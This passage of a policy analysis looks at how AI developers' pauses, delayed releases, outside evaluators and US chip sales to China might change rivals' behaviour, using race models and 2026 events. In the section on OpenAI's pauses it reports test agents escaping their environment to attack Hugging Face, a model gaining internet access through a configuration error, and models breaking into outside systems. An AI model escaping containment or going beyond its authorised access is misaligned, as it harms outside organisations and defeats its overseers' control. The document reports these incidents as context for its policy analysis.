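Suppose another month of development would raise all of A's future profits by 4% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. A will keep developing even if B has stopped. If the monthly risk is above 4%, A prefers to stop, provided that B stops too. If A stopped while B continued, A would still face the danger and would also lose customers.

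Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the risk equals the gain in profits. B can stop there because it knows A will see this and stop too. This is redirection without a third party, and B gives up very little.

B makes a real sacrifice by stopping earlier, because A carries on alone and takes customers from it. But the model implies that A will go no further than it would have against an active B, and may stop sooner. This follows from the assumption that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's own reward for advancing. The assumption is reasonable if firms compete for market share, since a firm with half the customers can still double its sales, while one with 90% can add only about a ninth. If customers abandon everything but the best product, however, A might have more reason to build on its lead.

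These results depend on firms quickly detecting each other's decisions. If detection takes a long time, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If detection is faster but still imperfect, every firm eventually stops, but each would like the other to stop first.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, like the dominant strategy hawk described earlier. If firms think this is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, they may either stop at once or race on. In that middle range, better detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped has more reason to wait.

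### Pausing and starting again

A developer rarely stops for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Society's ability to use AI safely, called the safety threshold, improves at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more advanced firm is beyond that threshold, and it persists during a pause until the threshold catches up.

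Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If the firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year and they run no risk. Keeping pace is then better for the two firms together if the danger from racing exceeds 5% a year.

What is better for the pair isn't always what each firm will do. Fudenberg and Koh derive three cases for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the safety threshold:

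- If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint between two level firms is not.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Pacing is easier to sustain when progress on safety is faster and firms are more patient, but even very fast progress on safety doesn't remove the racing equilibrium.

When firms pace, the one in front advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its competitor catches up. The one behind races until the two are level. So if the leader pauses, its rival will at first go faster than it does, and an observer might conclude that the pause has failed. The rival's response becomes clear only when it has caught up.

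In the racing equilibrium, A races whatever B does. In the intermediate case, A might therefore respond to B's pause by pausing too or by racing, depending on what the firms expect of each other, and B couldn't predict which from the risk or the profits alone. B has a stronger position when the risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm can partly protect itself by pausing alone, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. They use this to rule out endless racing even when firms can base their strategies on everything that has happened so far.

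The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would find restraint easier.

### Releasing a model later

A developer can keep working at full speed but delay a release to run more safety tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company doing this risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The delay is a concession if the company intends it to influence what those competitors do.

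Choi and colleagues model this choice with two firms and two periods. A firm can release its product in the first period, or keep testing it and decide in the second. An early release wins a larger share of the market and reveals to everyone whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it, but only after it has done some harm. Because developers use similar methods, the other firm also learns something about its own product from the release.

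An early release by B therefore gives A a reason to hurry, because it threatens A's market share, but also a reason to wait, because A can learn from B's release without releasing anything itself. Choi and colleagues find that if private testing is more informative than watching a competitor's release, an early release by one firm makes the other more inclined to release early too. They call the result a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

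This implies that waiting can also be contagious, though they don't analyse a firm that commits to wait. Suppose A earns the following amounts:

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10 | 3 |
| A releases early | 8 | 5 |

A does best by copying B. If B can commit to waiting, A waits and earns 10. But if the advantage of being first were larger, so that A earned 12 by releasing early while B waited, A would release early whatever B did. B's delay would then give A a bigger share of the market and leave B worse off.

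The opposite problem arises when tests reveal little and the two products are very similar. Each firm would then like the other to release first and discover the dangers. If B announces that it will wait, A can no longer learn from B's release and may have to release its own product to learn anything. Choi and colleagues derive the temptation to let the other firm go first, and the effect of B's announcement follows from it.

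In the model, a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the firms' technologies become more alike. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms move from releasing too early to hanging back, and eventually neither will release early. A developer's delay is therefore most likely to influence a rival when the danger is serious enough to make the rival hesitate, but not so great that the rival would have waited anyway.

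### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each one to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time.

Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but might suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or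 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how safely people played with a maximum risk of 90% and with one of 60%, though they had predicted safer play at 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. When players had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players liked risk from the start.

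The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out how players had behaved in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

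The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to choose Unsafe, because only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. A player with no hope of catching up could earn the extra 1.4 units in every round at no risk. A real developer that cuts corners while trailing can still cause an accident, so it has more reason to be careful than these players had.

The finding that players copied each other is the most useful one for the question of concessions, because it suggests that one player's restraint could spread. But no player could make a binding promise or hand anything over, and a setback hurt only the player who had it. An experiment that let one player commit to Safe for several rounds, and in which a disaster ended the game for both, would test the race models far more directly.

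In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, and added versions with up to five players. They found no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's last move or to being behind. With three to five players, the effect of a player's rank varied between models.

Pham and colleagues checked whether the language models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Changing the labels of the two actions, or supplying the correct arithmetic, sometimes changed what a model did. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for companies in such experiments, but they are not evidence for or against the finding that people copy their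 opponents.

### Closing a gap without falling behind

A leader worried about a rival racing to catch up could share some of its technology instead of slowing down. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races only until it draws level. If it is a year behind a leader that has paused, and the leader shares half of its advantage, the follower will catch up in six months and can then pause too. Sharing doesn't increase the danger, which in this model depends only on the more advanced firm. Fudenberg and Koh don't consider sharing technology, but their equilibrium implies that the follower would respond this way.

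Other models give reasons for caution. Emery and colleagues find that rivals who know the race is close cut corners on safety to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that two states, each choosing once between racing and pausing, both race when they are nearly level and don't consider a catastrophe bad enough to justify pausing.

These results differ mainly because of how long the contest lasts. In a single contest that a small advantage can decide, rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners when they are evenly matched. If each can watch the other and respond, neither can expect to keep an advantage for long, so evenly matched rivals have a reason to pause together. A leader should therefore share technology to calm a rival only if both will be able to see and match each other's next steps. Emery and colleagues also show that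 a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness contributes to the risk. A follower that receives advanced technology but not the means to handle it safely could therefore add to the danger even if it stops racing.

A leader that gives up too much may fall behind and start taking risks itself, because in the pacing equilibrium whichever firm is behind races. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case, which they call subversion. The leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

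A developer that concedes ground to a rival may later lower its own standards to catch up. This danger is easy to overlook because a conceder usually worries about its rival's behaviour and takes its own for granted. Suppose a cautious developer delays its next model by six months and falls four months behind. Its investors and staff may press it to catch up, and the quickest way may be to shorten its tests. A developer planning a concession should decide beforehand how far behind it can fall without abandoning its standards, and concede no more than that.

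### Telling a rival where one stands

A developer can also give up secrecy by showing a rival how advanced its systems are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning.

The model covers three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Teams compete harder when they learn that they are close, and less when they learn that they are far apart. With a wide gap, the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the team behind has little to gain by cutting corners.

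Suppose two evenly matched teams each have a 50% chance of winning, and one could pull slightly ahead by skipping a safety test. In a highly decisive race, that might raise its chance to 90%. In a less decisive race, where luck matters more, it might raise it only to 55%, which is hardly worth the danger. Emery and colleagues find that openness makes the race riskier than private knowledge does only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, openness makes the race safer overall, because the added caution of teams that are far apart outweighs the added risk-taking of teams that are close.

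If a developer revealed its position only when the gap was wide, rivals would soon learn to read its silence as a sign that the gap was narrow. A rule of always publishing the same measurements avoids this, because the act of publishing then reveals nothing beyond the measurements themselves.

A rival may also be racing because it overestimates the conceder's lead. Emery and colleagues cite work showing that teams may put too much into speed when they overestimate a rival's capability. By revealing its true capability, the conceder could slow such a rival without giving up prizes or resources, unless the two are almost level.

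A developer may know how capable a rival is without being able to check what it is doing now. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each firm can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its competitor reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one firm may be about to pull far ahead. A developer that opens its work to inspection should therefore agree beforehand on what happens if an inspector finds a sudden advance.

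### Conditions for redirecting another developer

For a concession to send a developer towards another target:

- **The two targets must draw on the same scarce resource.** The three-party General Lotto game assumes this. It is most plausible for computing power over a few months, and least plausible when one general model serves both markets.
- **The conceder must be able to give up enough without giving up the main prize.** This follows from the threshold in the same game, and fails if the rival cares mostly about being first to AGI.

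For a concession to make a developer slow down or take more care, without a third party:

- **The danger must be large compared with the profits from going further.** Fudenberg and Koh derive this both for firms that stop permanently and for firms that can pause.
- **The conceder must bind itself, and the rival must soon be able to see that it has complied.** Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support the first half, and the results on detection delays in *Racing to Ruin* support the second.
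- **The rival must expect restraint to last.** In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same pause can meet restraint or continued racing when the danger is intermediate.
- **For a delayed release, private tests must be informative and the advantage of being first must be modest.** This is an inference from the model of Choi and colleagues.
- **The conceder must not fall so far behind that it starts taking risks itself.** The race models imply this more clearly than the experiment of Fernández Domingos and Han shows it.
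- **The concession must influence the most reckless developer in the race.** This condition comes from Polborn's 2025 model, and matters most when a single careless developer could cause a disaster for all.
- **If the conceder reveals its position, the gap must be wide or the race must not be very decisive.** Emery and colleagues derive this for rivals that would otherwise know only their own capability.

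## Testing the idea on concessions made in AI

In 2026 the leading AI developers paused training, held back models and let outside inspectors into their offices, while the US government allowed Nvidia to sell stronger chips to China. The same questions apply to each step. What did the party give up, and did it intend to change a rival's behavior? Could the rival see the loss and rely on it? What did the rival do next, and could something else explain that response? The last question is the hardest to answer, because the developers were all reacting to the same accidents and governments.

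### Anthropic's refusal to pause alone

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it narrowed that promise, saying it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. The company was predicting that a rival would carry on as before, or even gain, if Anthropic held back.

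Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, criticized the change. He thought it showed that methods for judging and reducing the risks weren't keeping up with the technology. He also worried that without fixed triggers for stopping, the danger could grow gradually and never cause alarm.

The race models suggest another objection, since a developer that is behind can sometimes make the leader more careful by slowing down.

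Anthropic's policy change doesn't seem to have influenced any rival. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its own safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones, so if either company imitated the other, Anthropic probably imitated OpenAI.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company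 was also moving resources to safety.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

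OpenAI had safety reasons for all of this, and nothing suggests that it hoped to influence a competitor, so these weren't strictly concessions. But we can still see from them what rivals do when a leading developer stops for a while.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the second pause began. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic rushed to take advantage of the pause, because OpenAI hadn't yet made it public and no company trains, tests and launches a model in two days.

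Google's releases show the same problem. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's later slowdown, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. By then OpenAI was training again. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and, on 9 November, two more models, so it and Google together released at least seven models in about eight weeks. At that rate, a rival would release a model within days of almost any pause, whether or not the pause had any effect.

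Better evidence would be a rival moving up a release it had already scheduled, or internal messages like those made public in the Google search case. Neither kind of evidence seems to be public for these pauses.

Rivals also had little to respond to. OpenAI did not promise how long it would stop, and it did not announce until 23 October that it had restarted on 1 October. A competitor that slowed down between those dates would have been matching a pause that had already ended.

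On 31 August, 13 days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have been imitating OpenAI, but it had its own reason to pause, because its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The clearest unilateral delay came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called this a significant concession. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer than six weeks if the company wasn't satisfied with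 its safety progress by January.

Anthropic gave up more than the six weeks. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It also imposed a 14-day ban on using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop future models, except in safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. But smaller training experiments continued, so the company would recover part of the lost time.

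Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it was giving up about half its lead. The delay looks smaller when compared with how fast the technology was improving. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at that pace would still bring almost 1.8 times the progress of the year before.

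#### Whether Anthropic meant to move its rivals

Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model from theft and improve the model's behaviour, which it might have done even if it had no competitors. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes a strategy of changing other companies by example, which he calls a Race to the Top. When candidates take a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

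This mechanism differs from those in the theoretical models. The rival copies the conceder because it is losing staff or customers to it, and the conceder may end up better off. A concession like this can closely resemble advertising, but it could still make the rival more careful.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead the other companies. His more serious objection is that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic also encourages everyone else to race. Amodei thinks the example works best when the leading company sets it, but he accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

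Amodei was also addressing Congress. He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and he offered Anthropic's own steps as a first move towards such rules. That law would force rivals to slow down, which is a different mechanism from the one in the theoretical models.

#### Whether rivals could rely on it

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to go ahead.

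There is some outside evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. The earlier mention also suggests that the company had decided on the delay before presenting it as an example to the industry. METR's staff, who now work inside Anthropic, might be able to confirm the dates, but a rival couldn't check them itself.

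Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If investors were rewarding caution, the delay was less of a sacrifice than it seemed, and rivals could copy it without giving up much. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

#### What rivals did next

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system should become. This was probably not a response in kind, because they could hardly have settled such a position in a few hours, and a proposal about future systems is much easier to make than a decision to postpone a training run. Google's autumn releases aren't evidence of how it would respond, because they all came before the announcement. In early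 December it was still too soon to tell whether another developer would delay its training in response.

An earlier delay has had more time to show results. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic would have kept that lead if its rivals had held back equally, so its restraint apparently didn't lead them to do the same. But the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, and he had a reason to stress what his company had sacrificed.

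Delaying a release is also a weaker restraint than delaying a training run, since a developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research. Elon Musk, who runs another AI developer, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, rivals that reciprocate a slowdown will mostly hold back releases while continuing their internal research at the same pace.

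### The offer to let evaluators in

In September Amodei had made a different offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic would give up some secrecy and some control over what the public learned about it. Amodei said the company would do this unilaterally and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

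Amodei wanted others to follow. Altman replied directly to him that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, and promised the same kind of access. Of the AI cases, this is the clearest example of one developer imitating another, at least in what it promised.

#### What the two companies carried out

Anthropic started within about a month. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

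The terms may have been hard to win. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour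 such as deception. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Much of this access is deep, but it is less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

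Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can usefully tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm a point, but readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". His old job gave him a good view of what evaluators need, though he may have a grievance. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

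So OpenAI quickly copied the commitment but carried out a narrower version of it. This is a risk with any matched promise that doesn't specify terms. The party that goes first has to reveal how much access it will really give, while the other can take credit for matching and decide the details later.

#### Other reasons OpenAI had to agree

OpenAI faced other pressures besides Amodei's offer. In late September, OpenAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its programme to the accord, and that California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year.

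OpenAI might therefore have admitted evaluators without an offer from Anthropic. Or the offer might have influenced the accord, which then influenced OpenAI. Amodei's move probably affected the timing and content of Altman's promise more than the programme that OpenAI eventually set up.

Other observers were suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. A leader keeps its lead if all its competitors slow equally, so the call is weak evidence of how much Anthropic is willing to give up. Its decision to admit the evaluators is better evidence, because it did so without waiting for anyone else.

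Chinese commentators were harder to persuade. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei's essay combined an offer of openness with proposals for coordination among democratic countries, and Beijing evidently paid more attention to the coordination proposals, which excluded China.

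### Selling chips to China

When the American government allows chip sales to China, it makes a concession in an attempt to change what a rival builds. Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips, earns most of the money, while American AI developers face competitors with more computing power. The government hopes that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will have less reason to build their own, just as a firm may license its technology to deter a rival's research.

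Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within export limits the United States set in 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the chip there, but in July it said it would grant them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which can do more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20. The government would take 25% of the revenue. Under rules published in January 2026, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, buyers may not use them for military purposes, and China can receive no more than half the volume that goes to American customers. Nvidia must also certify that these exports won't delay American orders.

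#### The arguments on each side

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that refusing to sell chips to China would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and moving to other chips means rewriting and testing much of their code. If Chinese developers have to leave CUDA, Huawei gets their money and their help in improving its software. It might then sell its chips to the rest of the world.

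Critics reply that Chinese developers lack computing power most of all. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The H200 would therefore strengthen Chinese AI developers immediately, while any damage to Huawei would be slow and uncertain. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in limiting Chinese competition, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was still calling for strict export controls in November.

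Both sides accept that chips make the buyer stronger. They disagree about how much Chinese chip development each sale would prevent, which depends on why China is developing chips. The Chinese government wants a supply that Washington can't cut off, and will pay for one even if American chips are better and cheaper. Losing customers to Nvidia therefore may not discourage Huawei as it might an ordinary company deciding whether research would be profitable. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again within about three months, which probably strengthened the government's wish for a secure supply.

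#### What China did

China didn't take much of what the United States offered. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's televised remark about addiction had offended senior Chinese leaders, which suggests that a concession meant to make a rival dependent works less well when that purpose is announced publicly.

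Nvidia sold H20 chips worth $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when the licence requirement came in. In the quarter that ended in October, after the government had relented, it sold about $50 million worth.

The H200 has had a similar reception. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking the chip, and then that Beijing had approved a first batch for some large technology companies. In July, a US official still described H200 exports as "minimal".

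Meanwhile, China has kept developing its own chips. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would release new AI chips every year until 2028, but it has trouble making enough of them. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese manufacturers also struggle to make the fast memory that these chips need.

Huawei made its plans before Trump approved sales of the H200 and after years of American restrictions, so they don't prove that the policy failed. The policy has hardly been tested, because so few chips have been delivered. Unlike abandoning a prize, which needs nobody's consent, this concession required China to buy the chips, and Beijing could see that buying freely would weaken its own industry.

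So far there is no sign that the sales have redirected Chinese chip development. This was the only AI case in which the declared aim was to redirect a rival's capabilities. If China bought H200s in large numbers, researchers could look for an effect by comparing Huawei's sales, and the share of Chinese models trained on its chips, with what the company had planned beforehand.

### What antitrust law leaves possible

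Two AI developers could redirect each other's aggression most easily by agreement. One might leave coding tools to the other if the other stayed out of consumer assistants. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids this. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to divide markets as illegal without proof of harm, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court considered two companies that prepared law graduates for the bar exam. They had competed in Georgia until one agreed to leave the state to the other, and the other agreed to stay out of the rest of the country. The price of the Georgia course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held that the agreement was plainly unlawful. Customers were in the position of the third party in the General Lotto game, because they paid more when the two rivals stopped competing.

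A concern for safety doesn't excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to train more slowly might face the same objection, since a court could see the deal as a limit on output. Showing that common safety standards improved their products would help their case but wouldn't guarantee a win. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

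Companies have more room to cooperate when each stays free to set its own pace. Developers can generally share methods for testing models or publish joint standards, as long as they don't use the joint work to exchange prices or product plans. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the authorities of a joint project limit the damages they could owe. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. And they can lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the courts protect joint appeals to government.

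A developer can also slow down or leave a market on its own, since the ban on dividing markets applies only to agreements. But it has to be careful about how it announces the decision. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a public call that the company would stop undercutting its only rival to win that rival's customers. He added that the price war would resume if the rival didn't do the same. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, charged Valassis with inviting its rival to collude, though it didn't claim the rival had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006.

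A concession is therefore safest legally when it has no conditions, which is awkward for a developer that wants rivals to copy its restraint. "We will delay our next model by six weeks" is an independent decision. "We will delay as long as you do" would probably influence a rival more, because the rival would end the restraint by racing, but it comes much closer to what Valassis did. Anthropic attached no such condition to its November delay. A developer that wants to make its restraint conditional would do better to ask for a law, as Amodei has done, or to ask the authorities for their view first.

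Embedded evaluators are less of a problem, since checking a company's safety practices doesn't limit what it can sell. But METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its staff told one company about the other's training plans, they could help the two coordinate, so each company needs to know that what evaluators learn about its schedule will not reach its competitor.
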